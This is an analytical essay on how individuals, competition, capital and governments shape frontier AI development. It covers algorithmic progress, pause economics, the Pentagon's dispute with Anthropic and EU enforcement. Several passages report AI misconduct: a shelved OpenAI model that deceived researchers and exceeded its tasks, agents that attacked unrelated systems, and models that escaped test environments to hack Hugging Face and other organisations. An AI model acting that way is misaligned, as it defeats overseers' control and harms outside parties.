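The transformer's importance is easier to estimate. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, investigated whether progress in training methods came from a few large ideas or many small ones. They trained small models, changed one component at a time and measured how much compute each change saved. Most changes made training less than twice as efficient. The advantage of the transformer over the LSTM was about 77 times at the compute levels of 2017, and it grew with scale to an extrapolated 352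 times at those of 2023. A better balance between the size of a model and the amount of training data added a factor of 3.7. Because such gains multiply, their shares of the estimated total of 3,360 times have to be compared in logarithms:

(ln 352 + ln 3.7) ÷ ln 3,360 = 88%

The compute used for notable models grew by about 4.1 times a year, so making up for the loss of the transformer with 352 times as much compute would take ln 352 ÷ ln 4.1 = 4.2 years of growth. If nobody had found the transformer or any substitute, language models might have been about four years behind by 2023. Someone would probably have found a substitute, so the delay would likely have been shorter. The extrapolation is also long, because the largest models in these experiments had 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), while GPT-3 had 175 billion.

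Individuals can have more influence when a field advances through a few large ideas than through many small ones, because losing the person who would have had one small idea makes little difference. But several people may be close to finding the same large idea, in which case losing one of them would matter less.

OpenAI bet early on scaling up the transformer. In 2020 its researchers published formulas for how models improve with size, data and compute, and the company then trained GPT-3, which was more than 100 times the size of GPT-2. Others were heading in the same direction. Baidu's researchers reported similar patterns in 2017. Microsoft announced a model with 17 billion parameters three months before GPT-3, and a group led by Huawei matched GPT-3's size 11 months after it. OpenAI's formulas also led developers to make models too large for their training data. DeepMind corrected this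 in 2022, and the factor of 3.7 comes from that correction.

By the time ChatGPT came out, compute mattered more than any secret method. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analyses 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and attributes 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. The best models' training compute grew about 5,000-fold in that period, while shared improvements in method made training only 7.5 times as efficient. Company-specific methods explained 14 to 18% of the differences among models and mattered most for smaller ones. These findings are compatible with Gundlach and colleagues' result, because every major developer was already using transformers by 2022.

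Efficiency also varied widely within companies. After allowing for developer and date, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. If a company owed its success to a few brilliant researchers, one might expect its results to be more consistent, though some of its models were built for special purposes, which may explain part of the variation. The main results depend on a single set of exam-style questions, and the data end before most reasoning models were released.

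On this evidence, researchers look fairly replaceable at a company with enough compute. It is much less informative about the people who decided to buy the compute. Their decision may even have influenced which ideas other researchers looked for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were scaling up. If compute had stayed scarce, they might have learned to get much more out of small training runs, as university laboratories do to some extent now.

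### ChatGPT and the reasoning models

Several companies had chatbots by November 2022. Google had announced one, LaMDA, in 2021, and Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but did not release it. OpenAI's innovation was to offer a chatbot to the public for free. Claude and Google's Bard came out in March 2023, partly in response, so the public might have waited much longer if OpenAI had not gone first.

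Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) credits this first-mover advantage with making OpenAI look unstoppable until the autumn of 2025, after which Google's Gemini models overtook OpenAI's. OpenAI started a few months ahead and stayed in the lead for nearly three years. It also kept improving its models during those years, so the early release doesn't fully explain its lead. Still, OpenAI's decision to release and Anthropic's decision to wait probably changed who led the industry far more than they changed what the technology could do.

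Reasoning models spread even faster. These models work through a problem in a long series of written steps before answering, and developers train them by rewarding correct results. OpenAI previewed the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024 and hid its full reasoning from users. The Chinese company DeepSeek previewed its own in November, Google followed in December, and DeepSeek released the finished version, R1, in January 2025. R1 rivalled o1 at one-thirtieth of the cost, according to *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

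Secrecy therefore protected OpenAI's lead for about four months. Rivals had been working on related methods, and after September they also knew the approach could work. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, may have had more influence by sharing R1 openly than by the timing of its release. The company published its method and let anyone download the model, which made it much harder for a few American companies to keep reasoning models to themselves.

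### How far behind the followers are

Most measurements of the gap between leaders and followers compare open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with the closed models of the leading companies. Epoch AI does this with an index that combines many tests. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 separate tests, and its results depend heavily on whether the test questions are public.

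| Comparison of open with closed models | Lag of the open models |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index, October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI's general index, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| Epoch AI's cyber index, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI's furniture-assembly test, September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Private tests | 8 to 10 months |

The longer lags are probably more realistic for unfamiliar work, because developers can tune a model to public tests or accidentally train it on the answers. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, finds open models very far behind on a few unusual tests but unexpectedly strong on many others. The gap may also be growing. It was smallest around the release of R1, and *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models could fall as much as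 nine months behind.

The leading American companies are much closer together. Between 5 February and 8 April 2026, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta each released a model that scored between 155 and 157 on Epoch AI's index. Eight points on that index corresponded to about four months of progress, so the gap between these models was less than a month of progress and well within the margin of error. In August, Musk's Grok 4.6 scored about the same as OpenAI's best model on another index, according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026). In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts three leading American companies and a changing group of dozens of Chinese ones.

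If one of the leading American AI companies had vanished early in 2026, the public could therefore have got a similar model from another company within weeks. The longer-term effect would be harder to predict. Competitors can read a leading company's papers, train on its models' answers and hire its staff. Without that help, they could take much longer to make the same discoveries than they now take to catch up.

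Leading companies may also stop sharing new methods. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) acknowledges that this could slow their followers substantially, but argues that followers still catch up in the long run as long as some progress is shared across the whole field.

### What researchers' pay shows

Altman said Meta had offered his staff $100 million signing bonuses. Offers that large are good evidence that Meta expected to gain a great deal from hiring them, but the gain to the field could be far smaller.

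Suppose four teams are racing for a discovery worth $10 billion to whoever makes it first, and each has a rate of 0.25 per year. One team hires a researcher from a rival, which raises its own rate to 0.30 and lowers the rival's to 0.20. Its chance of winning rises from 25% to 30%, so the researcher is worth up to $500 million to the team. But the discovery comes no sooner on average, because the four rates still add up to one. If the researcher had come from a university outside the race, the team's expected winnings would have risen by about $360 million, and the discovery would have come 17 days sooner on average.

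Pay also depends on how much compute a researcher directs. Someone who makes a $10 billion computing budget 1% more productive saves the company $100 million, though its customers might never notice the difference. Recruits may also know a rival's methods, which helps their new employer but adds nothing to the field's knowledge.

Google published the design of the transformer in 2017 without charging for it. In 2024 it reportedly paid about $2.7 billion in a deal that brought back Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's eight inventors, from a start-up he had co-founded. Anyone could use the transformer by then, so Google was presumably paying for his future work and the start-up's technology.

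Meta's hiring is a partial test of how much individual researchers matter. The company recruited heavily from its rivals in the summer of 2025, and by April 2026 it had one of the four closely matched models on Epoch AI's index, after a long period in what Axios calls AI's second tier. The new researchers probably helped, but Meta also had an enormous amount of compute. Customers gained another option near the frontier, where several companies already offered much the same thing.

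## How far do competition and capital limit an executive's choices?

If an AI executive slows down, rivals will take the lead, customers and investors will move to them, and the board may look for someone more willing to hurry. If this happens to every cautious executive, only those who hurry will remain, and the pace of AI development will seem to be outside anyone's control.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe gave a general version of this argument in 2015. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. Many historians and sociologists rejected it because, when they studied inventions closely, they found people arguing and making choices. Dafoe suggested that both sides could be right at different scales. People's choices matter a great deal over a few years in one laboratory, but over decades and across many countries, military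 and economic competition weeds out the choices that leave people weaker. An army that refuses a better weapon loses to one that adopts it, and a firm that refuses a cheaper process loses its customers. The technology spreads because those who refuse it either change their minds or disappear.

How fast this happens depends on how much caution costs. Suppose two AI companies start with equal revenue. One doubles its revenue every year, while the other is more careful and grows by 60%. After *n* years,

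careful company's revenue ÷ rival's revenue = (1.6 ÷ 2)ⁿ = 0.8ⁿ

That is 80% after one year, 51% after three and 11% after ten. The careful chief executive might go years without facing an emergency and still end up running a minor company. Dafoe's mechanism therefore leaves executives a good deal of freedom in the short run and in matters that have little effect on who wins.

Competition tightly limits an AI executive's choices today only if rivals are close, slowing down is costly, and investors or boards punish it. Rivals are close, since four American companies were nearly level early in 2026. The cost of slowing down depends largely on how a company pays for its compute.

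### Who owns the compute

A small group of firms controls much of the infrastructure for advanced AI. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) names Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, and treats Nvidia separately but as equally strategic because of its chips and related software. High fixed costs favour companies that can fund large projects themselves or reserve scarce capacity years ahead. Their advantage grows because more compute leads to better models, which attract customers, whose payments buy more compute. Marciniak also points out that several competing models may depend on the same cloud provider or chip supplier, so developers can have few suppliers even when customers have many products to choose from.

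Alphabet is in the strongest position, because it owns data centres, designs some of its own chips and makes frontier models. Anthropic has relied on renting computing capacity, including from a competitor. Willison (2026) quotes a filing by Musk's company SpaceX, which discloses that Anthropic will pay it $1.25 billion a month for capacity through May 2029. At the full price, the 35 months from July 2026 would cost about $44 billion. But either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice, so the firm commitment at any time is about $4 billion.

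That clause would let Musk take a large amount of compute away from a rival within three months, though he would give up $15 billion a year by doing it. Amazon and Google also supply Anthropic with compute, and they can influence it without a vote if it can't easily replace them as suppliers.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Published totals for Anthropic's future compute spending differ widely, presumably because they include different things. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future compute and infrastructure leases. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives its higher figure in the title and reports that the company plans to set up its own data centres. Mowshowitz puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion and expects Anthropic to need more.

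For comparison, Mowshowitz reports that the company had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of about $67 billion a year, and had $131 billion on hand before it sold shares to the public.

| Estimate | Total | Years of revenue at the third-quarter rate | Share that the money on hand would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffman and colleagues | $417 billion | 6.2 | 31% |
| Forlini | Up to $567 billion | 8.4 | 23% |
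| Mowshowitz | About $800 billion | 11.9 | 16% |

On any of these figures, Anthropic is counting on growth. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while the company is bound by its compute commitments. Its adjusted operating margin was 11% in the third quarter, so its costs were about $15 billion. If those costs were fixed, losing 11% of its revenue would wipe out the profit.

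Even so, Anthropic could probably survive a pause. If its revenue halved to $8.4 billion a quarter and its costs stayed at $15 billion, it would lose $6.6 billion a quarter, and $131 billion would last about five years. This estimate is too generous, since the adjusted margin leaves out some expenses and costs will rise as new capacity arrives. But it suggests that a six-month pause would be very expensive but would not bankrupt the company. The greater danger is a long slowdown that begins just as the largest payments fall due.

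Anthropic's executives also chose to sign these contracts. Their decisions in 2026 are part of the reason capital limits what they can do in 2028, and a more cautious successor would inherit the payments. An executive who expects to want to slow down later has a reason to sign shorter leases now, even at a higher price.

### How investors punish a founder

Investors can't dismiss a founder who controls the votes, but they can sell their shares. This lowers the share price, which makes it more expensive to raise money and to pay staff in stock. In October 2022 Meta's share price fell by about a quarter in one day, after Zuckerberg stuck to his plans for heavy spending on virtual reality and AI. Within two weeks he had announced 11,000 redundancies. Shareholders influenced his ambitions much less than his budget, and he kept the virtual-reality division, which lost about $16 billion the following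 year.

They were also punishing him for spending too much, which is roughly the opposite of what a cautious AI executive would do. Investors don't always want speed, and they might tolerate a slowdown that cut costs if they didn't expect a competitor to take the company's customers in the meantime.

### A six-month pause

Suppose the leading company is three months ahead of its nearest rival and stops improving its models for six months. Both companies normally advance at the same speed and release their work as soon as it is ready. The table shows capability in months of progress beyond the leader's starting point.

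| Months since the pause began | Leader if it had not paused | Leader | Rival | Delay to the best available AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 months |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 months |
| 9 | 9 | 3 | 6 | 3 months |

The rival catches up after three months and then sets the pace. The best AI that anyone can use ends up three months later than it would have been, while the former leader has gone from three months ahead to three months behind. In general,

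delay = the smaller of the lead and the length of the pause

If the leading company were three months ahead, pausing for two months would delay the best available AI by two months and leave the company a month ahead. A pause by the second-place company would not delay the best available AI.

With several companies less than a month apart, one that slowed down alone could delay the frontier by a few weeks at most. Anthropic uses similar reasoning. Mowshowitz interprets its filing to mean that the company is willing to admit outside evaluators on its own but wants the rest of any slowdown to apply across the industry. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post, says that in February 2026 the company dropped the one line in its safety policy that could have stopped a release. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that such promises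 no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

This reasoning applies to the frontier as a whole. But a company can prevent its own model from doing something dangerous by holding it back, whatever its rivals do.

### When the arithmetic fails

The three-month limit assumes that the rival keeps its pace even without a leader to learn from. Suppose instead that the rival advances at half speed once it has caught up and has nobody to copy. By the end of the pause, it is ahead by only a month and a half of normal progress. The old leader then resumes at full speed and draws level in the ninth month, when both companies are where the leader would have been in the third month without the pause. The delay is now the full six months, and the old leader moves back in front. A pause by a company that everybody copies can therefore delay progress by much longer than the company's lead.

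Rivals might also follow the leader's example. A LessWrong forum discussion, *what if anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, suggests that Musk might cooperate if someone got serious about pausing. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, claims that rivals already copy Anthropic in smaller matters. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why they did so, and says those companies soon take more interest in the practice, an effect he calls a "race to the top".

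Amodei has an interest in believing this, because it justifies building a technology he considers dangerous. It has some support, since OpenAI also agreed to admit outside evaluators after Anthropic committed to doing so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company at the front also encourages others to race towards superintelligence. If that effect is larger, rivals are copying Anthropic's speed more than its safety measures.

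A pause can also achieve less than the table suggests. The rival might speed up by hiring the leader's frustrated researchers and winning its customers. Or the leader might stop releasing models but keep training them in private, then release six months of progress at once. In that case, the pause would only have delayed the public's access to the new models.

### The model OpenAI did not release

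On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a major model that "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help. According to Gangwar (2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks.

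OpenAI's decision not to release the model shows that competition left it some room for choice. But the decision was probably a smaller sacrifice than it appears, because OpenAI already had other new products. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*. Customers therefore waited a month or so longer for an improvement to a model that was only weeks old.

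Almost any chief executive might have made the same decision, because the faults would have been bad for business too. A company that pays for an AI agent to handle its accounts doesn't want one that deceives people and opens applications without permission. The timing also made a release awkward, because Altman had endorsed a slower pace 16 days earlier and was about to sign a safety accord at the White House. The public record doesn't show how much of the decision was his and how much was made by the staff who ran the tests.

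The case is good evidence that a frontier company can withdraw a flawed model at short notice. Only a harder case would show how much freedom executives have, such as one where customers badly want a model, the safety staff distrust it, and a rival is about to match it.

### Different choices under similar pressure

Leaders in similar positions disagreed publicly in September 2026 about whether to slow AI development, which suggests that competition doesn't dictate all their choices. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg wanted each company to ensure the safety of its own models, arguing that legal liability already gives it enough reason to. Huang thought that market forces were sufficient and new laws unnecessary. Nadella welcomed "deliberate pacing" but didn't want a handful of companies to control it. Hassabis proposed a standards body, probably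 funded by industry, to test frontier models, and Musk suggested that competitors examine each other's models for a week or two.

Business interests partly explain what AI leaders say about slowing down, but a company's position in the race doesn't fully predict it. Nvidia sells more chips when everybody hurries, and Meta had spent heavily to catch up. Musk had also spent heavily to catch up, yet he supported Amodei's call to slow down.

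Companies have also made different choices about whether to release their models openly. From 2023, Meta let people download its Llama models, while OpenAI and Anthropic kept their leading models closed. Openness was easier for Zuckerberg to choose because Meta earned most of its money from advertising and could afford to give away what the other two were selling. But Google also earned most of its money from advertising, and it kept its best models closed.

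Zuckerberg and Musk have made bets that a more conventional chief executive would have struggled to get a board to approve. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and hired its 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, then announced xAI that July. In 2024 xAI built one of the world's largest AI data centres, in Memphis, in about four months.

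Other technology companies were also spending enormous sums, so AI would probably have received much of the money without these two men. Their decisions made more of a difference to the number of serious competitors. One executive's free choice can constrain all the others, as the entry of xAI did by giving every other company one more rival to worry about. Its data centres also later supplied Anthropic with compute.

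The companies' choices about raising capital differed too. Altman announced in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, saying it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Anthropic, which also had large safety ambitions and large compute bills, sold shares two months later. Altman may have had other reasons for waiting, but the need for capital did not force both companies to make the same choice.

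### Offers to slow down together

The heads of four leading laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September 2026. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Amodei published an essay at 10 a.m., Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Hassabis called the direction correct at 7 p.m.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian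 countries. Anthropic unilaterally committed to only the first step.

A company risks very little by making a conditional offer if nobody expects the condition to be met. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise he would take the announcement as an attempt to shape regulation in their favour. The companies can fairly reply that pausing alone would achieve little, though an insincere company would give the same reply.

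Whether such an offer could work depends on what each company most wants. Suppose that, for each of two companies, it is worth 3 if both slow down, 1 if both race, and 0 to slow down alone. If racing ahead of a cautious rival is worth 4, each company does better by racing whatever the other does, and they need some way to enforce an agreement. If it is worth only 2, because the executives are frightened of what hurried AI might do, a company should slow down when its rival is likely enough to do so. With *p* as the probability that the rival slows down, the condition is

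3*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* > ½

If five rivals decide independently whether to slow down, each would need to be about 87% likely to keep its word for there to be an even chance that all five do (0.87⁵ ≈ ½). Trust therefore has to be quite high even among people who all sincerely want to slow down. Evaluators inside each company would help, because they could tell the other companies if it was cheating.

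An agreement to slow down is easier to reach because there are few companies, their leaders know each other, and each can retaliate if another breaks its promise. But Zuckerberg refused to take part, and Meta had a model level with the others in April. An agreement without Meta might gain only the few weeks it would take Meta to pull ahead. The companies also had no common definition of "slow". Altman wrote that progress should be "slower than it otherwise could be" but would remain rapid, which is compatible with almost any speed. An agreement also faced legal obstacles, and Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination would need government support.

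Later that month Meta and Nvidia did sign the White House accord on audits, internal controls and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." So these companies can agree on safety procedures, but agreeing to slow down is much harder because any company that stays out gains from the others' restraint.

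Even if all American companies agreed to slow down, competition from China would limit the delay. Amodei wrote that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk, but that democratic countries can slow down only by as much as they lead China. Measurements put the best open models, most of them Chinese, about three to ten months behind the frontier. If those figures are right, American companies acting together could delay the frontier far longer than one company could alone, but by less than the year Amodei wants. The rest would have to come from an agreement with China or from measures that slow Chinese developers.

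### Whose vision directs the technology?

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson give individuals a much larger role in *Power and Progress* (2023). They argue that a technology can usually develop in several profitable directions, and that powerful people choose among them according to their own vision of what the technology is for. In their account, powerful people get their way largely by persuading others, which is easier for those who already have wealth, status and a record of success.

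One of their main examples is Ferdinand de Lesseps, the Frenchman behind the Suez Canal, which opened in 1869. His success there helped him persuade investors to pay for a canal through Panama, also at sea level, without locks. That design worked in a flat desert but was unworkable in a mountainous rainforest. About 20,000 people died, many from disease, and the company collapsed in 1889. The United States later finished a Panama canal that used locks.

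Acemoglu and Johnson think today's technology leaders are making a comparable mistake by trying to build machines that match or replace people. They would prefer machines that make workers more useful, but they doubt that competition will produce enough of them while these leaders' vision dominates the industry.

Critics object that nobody can reliably predict which inventions will replace workers. A program that writes code may put one programmer out of work and let another start a company. Dafoe's argument suggests another objection, that if tools for helping workers were as profitable as tools for replacing them, some ambitious rival would build them and win. Acemoglu and Johnson can answer that investors and engineers follow fashion as well as profit, so profitable tools may go unbuilt for a long time.

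Competition seems to have pushed AI companies' models towards the same abilities, even though the companies' leaders describe very different visions. It has done less to make the companies agree on openness, outside evaluators or when to sell shares, and a leader's own views probably matter more in those decisions.

De Lesseps's career fits both theories. His vision determined how the company dug for eight years, until the money ran out. Several AI executives have far more money than he had, and investors cannot outvote them, so they could persist with a mistaken vision for a long time before competition stopped them.

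## How much control do governments and voters have over AI companies?

A government can stop a company in days by banning its product or cutting off its supplies, but governments have used few of these powers against frontier AI companies.

| Power | Who holds it | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Excluding a supplier from military work | US Department of War | Used against Anthropic in March 2026, and still in court |
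| Forcing a company to supply the government | US president | Threatened against Anthropic, but not used |
| Inspecting AI models, restricting their sale and fining their makers | European Commission | Requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Licensing advanced chips | US Department of Commerce | A rule on remote use took effect in November 2026 |
| Halting a founder's share sale | Chinese regulators | Used against Jack Ma's Ant Group in 2020 |
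| Banning or capping data centres | Many US towns and counties | Used in November 2026 |

A power can influence a company without being used, just as the threat of a failing grade changed what the student in Dahl's example read. If a regulator never fines anyone, companies may be ignoring it, or they may fear it enough to obey without being fined.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The most open conflict so far between a government and the head of an AI company began as a contract negotiation. This account comes mainly from the court record in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with the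 company worth up to $200 million.

Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system would pick a target and attack it by itself. These limits existed only in the contract. Once the military had a copy of Claude, Anthropic could not see what people asked it or switch it off.

In the autumn of 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract.

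Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Alternatively, Hegseth might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production for national security, to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

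The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the designation and told all military contractors to end all business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. The label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments, according to *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026).

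Emil Michael, the official who had negotiated with Amodei, set out the written justification afterwards in a four-page memo dated 2 March, in which he called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and told him, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts and two laws

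Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws. Both let the department exclude a supplier that poses a supply-chain risk. The law in the California case covers sabotage by "an adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", which makes it easier to apply to an American company with no foreign ties. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided the Washington case in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

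| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Was Anthropic a security risk? | No, since it could not alter or disable a model the military already had | Yes, since restrictions built into Claude might stop it from working as the military needed |
| Why did the government act? | Mainly to punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
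| Result | Designation and wider boycott unlawful | Exclusion of Claude from the department's supply chain lawful |

The rulings conflict partly because the laws differ and partly because the courts read the facts differently. Rita Lin, the California judge, noted that Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the department gave the company a high security clearance. The record contained no mention of a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. The two majority judges in Washington gave more weight to occasions when Claude had refused requests from government users. Lin had considered one such refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem when it found out.

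The judges also differed over how far to trust the government in wartime. Lin had temporarily blocked the measures in her case in March. In April, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Washington court refused to suspend the other designation because it did not want to manage how the department obtains AI during "an active military conflict". MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, wrote that the two decisions together excluded Anthropic from Pentagon contracts but left it free to work with other agencies. The final rulings left that arrangement largely in place.

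On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would agree to the rehearing. The prediction rests on only three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

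### Which side needed the other more?

The contract was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.15% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The share was larger in February, when the company was smaller, but Amodei could clearly afford to lose the contract.

The boycott was far more dangerous. Anthropic told the California court that it could lose several billion dollars in revenue in 2026, and that more than a hundred business customers had contacted it with doubts about working together. A company suing the government has reason to describe the damage as large, though the government did not rebut these figures. The March injunction removed much of the danger within a month. Amodei kept both his conditions, but nobody knows whether he would have kept them through a year of the full boycott.

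Hegseth had threatened both to expel Anthropic as a danger and to conscript it as essential, and Lin pointed out that these threats were hard to reconcile. The threat to conscript Anthropic implied that the military needed Claude. Removing Claude also proved difficult. The department had planned to finish by the end of August but did not stop using Anthropic's products until early October, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean article based on BBC reporting. Claude was embedded in several systems, including Maven, a Palantir platform that the military uses to sort and analyse intelligence.

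Other parts of the government wanted more of Anthropic's technology. In April, officials were discussing how to use Mythos, a new Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity skills, and news reports said the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA were starting to deploy it. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that by June, parts of the NSA had lost access to a later version because of the dispute. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) describes an administration that still did not fully agree about the company in September.

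The Pentagon therefore relied on Claude for about seven months after deciding to stop using it. It could switch because OpenAI, Google and xAI were available to take over the work, and Hegseth had told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. If all four companies had insisted on the same two conditions, Hegseth would have had to accept them, force a company to supply its AI without them, or do without. Competition between AI companies gave the government much of its power over Anthropic. It also limited the effect of Amodei's refusal, which kept Claude out of certain uses but did not stop the Pentagon from using other companies' AI for them.

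Hegseth said that the president and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Critics of AI companies make much the same complaint. Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders had once suggested that the department call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. Hegseth's objection to that arrangement is a good one, because no commander would want to depend on reaching a supplier by phone. But it is a weak objection to the company's refusal to sell something for one purpose, since refusing does not put the company in command of the army and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

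Other companies now have to consider what could happen if they refuse a demand from the Pentagon. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the September ruling leaves contractors more uncertain. CCIA, a trade association, supported Anthropic in court, so it isn't neutral, but a ruling that lets the government treat a supplier's refusal of a contract term as a security risk would worry any supplier.

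### What the European Union can do

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for developers on transparency and reducing risk. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce them against the makers of general-purpose models. The Next Web reported that month that the Commission can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the European market, and fine its maker up to 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

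For all other companies, the maximum fine is 3% of annual sales, or about 11 days' worth. At Anthropic's third-quarter sales rate, that would be about $2 billion, or about a quarter of its annual profit at the adjusted margin it reported. The actual maximum would be lower because the law uses the previous year's sales. If a company's sales double every year, 3% of last year's sales is 1.5% of this year's. A company could treat such a fine as a cost of moving fast, but it would find an order to withdraw its models from Europe much harder to ignore.

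The Commission's first large test concerns AI agents that escaped. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October the Commission asked both companies for more information. It may open formal investigations in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, the Commission says only that it is assessing their replies.

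The Commission's case may fail, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risk. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers were already contesting the Act's reach in October. If the lawyers are right, the Act covers a model once it is on sale but may not cover the months before, when the company is first finding out what the model can do.

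The process also moves more slowly than the industry. An investigation opened in December would begin about five months after OpenAI's disclosure. In that time OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and launched GPT-6.2 Astra.

### American control over chips

The US government can slow AI developers in China, even though it has no authority over them, because they depend on chips that American companies design. Export rules had already restricted sales of the best chips to China, but Chinese developers could rent time on the same chips in other countries' data centres. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

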